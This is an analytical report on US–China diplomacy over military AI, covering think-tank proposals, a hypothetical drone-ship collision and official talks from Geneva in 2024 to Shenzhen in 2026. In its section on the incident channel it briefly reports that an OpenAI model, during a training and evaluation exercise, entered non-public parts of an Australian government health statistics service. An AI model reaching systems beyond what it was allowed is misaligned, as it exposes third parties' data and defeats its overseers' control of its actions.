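In CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), Stokes, Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker turned to nuclear weapons and included Russia. They judge an application of AI by the role it leaves to humans, whether its failure alone could bring down the whole system, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Of their eight recommendations, the one that adds most to the earlier work is to develop policy and technical criteria for exactly how and when humans stay in the loop. These would cover all processes connected with nuclear weapons, including those that lead up to a launch decision. They also want official reviews of the American arsenal to cover AI, and want Washington to consult allies that rely on its nuclear protection.

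Few others had gone that far. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found no dedicated framework for AI and nuclear weapons, and noted that existing initiatives dealt mainly with human control over the decision to use these weapons. That October, RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025) described both Washington and Beijing as opaque about AI's role in nuclear command. That opacity makes it hard to negotiate criteria for the systems involved.

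Stokes and Daniel Remler wrote CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* in May 2026, before a meeting between the two presidents in Beijing. They proposed that experts from both governments work out what human control of nuclear weapons requires in practice, and that the talks expand to conventional weapons. By then armed forces had used AI to plan and target strikes in Ukraine and the Middle East, so there was more to discuss than in 2023. Stokes and Remler wanted the presidents to order their militaries to discuss the details. They suggested starting with specific questions, such as what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if two countries' drone ships collide.

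### A collision at sea

Suppose an American drone ship is listening for submarines 100 nautical miles off Hainan, inside China's exclusive economic zone, and a Chinese drone ship is following it. Interference cuts both ships off from their operators, and the ships collide at night. The collision disables the American ship, and a Chinese warship and an American destroyer both head toward it.

A rule in the style of INCSEA would mainly help prevent the collision. Both navies would program their vessels to keep clear and to follow at a safe distance, and would agree not to interfere with navigation sensors. If the vessels still collided, radar tracks might show which one broke the rules. But "keep clear" is an instruction for captains, who can judge what another captain is about to do. Two programs might each follow the rules and still react to each other in a way that neither navy had tested.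 Horowitz and Scharre point to financial markets, where even simple algorithms have interacted in complex ways. The rule also would not settle the old dispute over American surveillance, so the two governments would probably disagree about the cause of the collision, as Shugart warned in War on the Rocks.

A duty to notify could help both before and after the collision. Beforehand, each navy might announce that it was operating drones in the area, and a vessel that had lost contact with its operators might broadcast a warning. Afterwards, the US Navy would tell China at once that nobody had ordered the collision, much as the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement requires governments to report an unexplained incident. This would help because the Chinese captain cannot tell from a drone's behaviour what its owners intended. But a navy that has lost contact with its vessel may not know what happened,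 and navies will be reluctant to announce surveillance missions in advance. The notice also would not prove that the collision was an accident, since a government that had ordered it would say the same.

A hotline would let the two commands agree to hold back the approaching warships and arrange the return of the wreck. It fails if Beijing does not answer, or if the American officer on the line has no explanation or cannot recall other drones that have lost their links. If armed drones nearby respond automatically, fighting could start before anyone places the call.

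The absence of a crew would probably help most in settling the incident. The 2001 collision was harder to settle because it left a dead pilot and a detained crew. The Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 but returned it within days.

### The main objections

Kahl, who favours cooperation, acknowledges that military AI is hard to inspect. Similar AI software may run on both military and civilian networks, and an observer can rarely distinguish a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. Proving what the software does could expose secrets or security flaws. Horowitz and Scharre reply that other countries can watch how a drone behaves even if they cannot read its code. That is a good answer for drones in peacetime, although an update could change a drone's behaviour overnight. But foreign sensors cannot observe decision-support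 software running inside a headquarters, so the two governments would have to rely on each other's word or on spies.

China would resist stronger verification. Shugart reports that China tends to think inspections favour the stronger country and wants trust to come before verification. American negotiators usually hope that verification will create trust.

Washington would also be asking China to cooperate on AI while trying to slow Chinese progress in it. Beijing could reasonably suspect that questions about testing were meant to find weaknesses, especially since Stokes and Sullivan recommend gathering more intelligence on Chinese systems in the same list. In testimony in 2024, Stokes advised coordinating with allies and taking account of technology and markets to keep restrictions from being self-defeating, but did not discuss whether the restrictions might make China unwilling to talk.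 Kahl replies that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control at the height of their rivalry. That precedent shows that competition need not prevent an agreement, but it gives less reason to expect one with China, which has repeatedly cut off military contacts to show displeasure over other matters. The proposals most likely to survive are those that require little information to be shared, such as rules for drones at sea.

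Critics in Washington have the opposite worry, that China would sign and then cheat. Horowitz and Scharre partly agree, because democracies often have internal procedures that make them keep their agreements. Stokes and Remler concede that Beijing has a poor record, citing the 2015 cybersecurity agreement, in which both governments promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain. They answer that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can ask China to behave responsibly without giving up any American capability. This argument works for human control of nuclear weapons and for safe conduct at sea, where Washington would be promising to do what it already intends to do. It would not work for a ban on drones in China's exclusive economic zone, which would restrict American forces far more than Chinese ones. The cyber agreement was also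 unusually easy to break in secret, whereas a navy would know within hours if its drone ship were rammed.

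## What have the official US–China AI talks produced?

When Stokes and Sullivan made their proposals in July 2023, the United States and China had never held government talks devoted to AI. By early December 2026 they had held at least two rounds, in Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2026, and their presidents had discussed AI at several summits. They made their clearest commitment on military AI in November 2024, when both governments said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 they also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have published no rules for using it.

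### From the PLA's refusals to the Lima statement

The Pentagon had already tried to raise the risks of military AI with the PLA. Gregory Allen, who worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon before joining the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, wrote in 2022 that the PLA had refused to discuss those risks in the two countries' defence talks. This is an American account, and we can only guess at the PLA's reasons. The PLA may think it is behind and not want to answer questions about what its systems can do.

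Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on November 15, 2023, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI and how to make it safer. The South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that they would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such promise.

The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation that included officials responsible for science, industry and the internet. Neither government named a military participant. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, which Washington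 had said in advance it would not negotiate. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another session. Two months later China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

Biden and Xi reached an agreement in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both governments reported that the presidents had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and had said that the two countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The nuclear promise is specific enough that a violation would be recognizable, but the promise on military AI is so general that either government could claim to be keeping it whatever it built.

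It is uncertain how much the Geneva session contributed to the nuclear statement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a 2026 newsletter article on AI safety in China, credits the session with producing it. But American officials were asking for such a promise before the delegations met. Early that May, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match one that the United States, Britain and France had already made. Both sides also gave up little by making the promise, since neither was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself.

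No formal AI talks took place in 2025. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that October, and the Chinese account listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, but they arranged no talks. The gap in talks lasted until Trump went to Beijing the following spring.

### AI joins the trade talks

During Trump's visit of May 13–15, 2026, the two presidents agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue without saying what it would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful AI models from spreading to "non-state actors", meaning groups such as terrorists and criminals. He said talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

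The talks began about four months later. On September 20, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade consultations and also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Before the meeting, Bessent told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, that the agenda would include both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, whose weights their makers keep private. He also said he wanted to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems", but did not mention weapons.

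Putting AI in the trade talks makes the AI dialogue less likely to lapse after one meeting, as it did after Geneva. New York was the eighth round of these trade consultations, and both presidents want results from them. But if the trade truce collapses, the AI talks could collapse with it. The arrangement also puts AI alongside export controls, the dispute that spoiled the Geneva session, and leaves it to officials who neither command forces nor buy weapons.

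Xi made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. On September 25, the White House published its account of the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two governments would discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, according to the text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", and the White House said both presidents had agreed to use the term.

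The Chinese government did not use that term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026". The two versions otherwise match almost word for word, so the difference seems to be in vocabulary. Neither lists topics, names the ministries that will attend, or mentions military AI. Before the summit, Trump wrote that SI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control.

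### The incident channel

The September agreement also provided for what the Chinese version calls "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Bessent has since described it as a direct way for each government to alert the other to a serious incident involving its models. The governments have not said who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. They have also set no deadline for a reply. By comparison, the 1963 hotline memorandum specified the route of the cable and the number of teleprinters.

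A recent incident shows why the missing definitions matter. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington could have reported the intrusion only after learning of it from the company, and no published rule requires the company to tell the government within a set time. It is also unclear whether a break-in that did no visible damage would count as "serious". If the model had entered a PLA network, Chinese officers might have treated the intrusion as an American cyberattack before anyone in Washington knew about it.

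Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which EconoTimes summarized. LaRoche cited the crisis links between Washington and Moscow as an example, but said that the United States and China have no shared understanding of which incidents deserve a warning or how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A second agreement from September may matter more for the armed forces. The Chinese version lists eight main results, then adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) likewise reported that the governments would speed up work on military crisis communications. This resembles the general crisis mechanisms that Stokes and Sullivan wanted, and officers would presumably use it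 after a collision between drones. But neither government has connected it to AI or said how its staff would share information with those running the AI channel, although an incident involving a model and a military network could concern both.

### What happened in Shenzhen?

On November 10, 2026, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither topic, so Washington may only be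 hoping to discuss them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The American and Chinese accounts of what they agreed on AI are hard to reconcile. In the official Chinese report, reprinted in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report mentions no promise about military AI by either president. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that the two had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

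The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent went much further, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

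The broad version would require much more than the narrow one. Firing back from a drone ship under attack is a military decision, so the broad version would require a person to take part. Under the narrow version, a commander could approve an operation at the start and leave the rest to software. No government is likely to begin a major operation with no human involvement, so the narrow version would change little. Even the broad version does not specify whether the person must approve a decision or merely know about it.

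The Chinese report mentions no military promise. Xi may still have made one, since governments often leave things out of such reports, but Beijing published the Lima commitment and had an obvious chance to publish this one. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until one of them publishes a text, it is safer to treat the understanding as an American description of a conversation than as a second Lima statement.

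It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count that meeting as the exchange. As of November 17 they had announced no date for a separate session, and there seems to be no public account of one since. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

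The Shenzhen meeting did not settle the dispute over technology either. Three days before it, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the APEC summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

### Do the talks cover military AI?

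The table compares the results with the main proposals of Stokes and Sullivan and their colleagues.

| Proposal | What the governments have agreed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | In 2024 both said that humans should control the decision to use them | A definition of control, and any rule for AI in warning or targeting |
| Crisis communication | A channel for AI incidents and a planned memorandum between the militaries | Triggers, staff and reply times for the AI channel |
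| Exchange of military testing procedures | Nothing, though Washington wants to compare tests of advanced models before release | Chinese agreement, and any mention of military systems |
| A shared ranking of military AI risks | Nothing | Talks to begin one |
| Rules for drones at sea and in the air | Nothing specific to drones | Agreed conduct and signals |
| Talks on AI in conventional war | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Washington | A published text and Chinese confirmation |

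The dialogue is mainly about the most advanced commercial models, their misuse by non-state actors and the damage they could do through hacking. Bessent's stated aims all concern these subjects, and even when describing the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, Bessent brought up "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The officials named at the New York session were responsible for finance and trade. Neither military appears to have taken part in any round of the AI talks, although both have a role in the planned crisis memorandum.

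Commercial models are still relevant to war because an AI model that breaks into another country's networks can cause a crisis whether a company or an army runs it. A working alert channel could help in either case. But most of the dangers Stokes described come from military systems, such as drones and software that advises commanders. Treasury officials cannot explain how those systems behave, and no agreement so far requires the people who can explain it to discuss these systems.

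The United States and China also both declined to endorse a multilateral declaration of principles in February 2026, at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible military use of AI. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed it. Both had supported a similar but looser text at the first of these conferences, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the next one, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. China has also not joined the separate political declaration that the United States launched in 2023. The declarations are not legally binding, so refusing them frees neither military from an enforceable rule, but it leaves the two countries' negotiators without a recent shared text on conventional military AI to start from.

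### What should the talks cover?

The American writers MacCarthy and Schonander would confine the dialogue to technical exchange. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though distrust could hinder even that. Engineers can compare ways of testing a model without their governments first resolving their differences over Taiwan. A purely technical dialogue also would not require the PLA to discuss its weapons. That may be necessary to get China to attend, but it means the talks would not address those weapons.

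Stokes and Remler of CNAS want to start with military AI and have the presidents order their armed forces to take part. The talks so far give this approach some support, because the one confirmed military commitment, on human control, came from the two presidents in Lima after a session between officials had ended in complaints. But presidents can approve a sentence on human control more easily than officers can agree on what it requires, and there has been no visible effort since Lima to reach that agreement.

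Chinese specialists are also divided. *China-US launch AI dialogue* collected several views published around the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and would focus on narrow problems through exchanges on testing, agreed terminology and exercises in which both countries work through AI-related emergencies. She also warns that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Her list is close to what the technical camp in the United States wants, but the exercises would be more useful to soldiers than comparing test scores.

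Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants exchanges to be reciprocal and says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States had written. That could complicate Bessent's plan to compare tests, since Beijing may suspect that "best practices" means American practices. Cai accepts talks on AI in nuclear command but does not want security concerns used as an excuse to restrict civilian AI. She also thinks poorer countries must have a say. By contrast, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argues that only China and the United States can lead the world towards an effective system of rules.

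Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, comes closest to the CNAS position. Sun would extend the Lima commitment to Britain, France and Russia, and have Washington and Beijing work out detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so the two governments would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable. Stokes and Remler want much the same, so this is probably the most promising subject for a military negotiation. But none of these Chinese specialists speaks for the government or the PLA. A negotiation about nuclear command would need officers who know the systems, and the PLA has not yet sent any to the AI talks.
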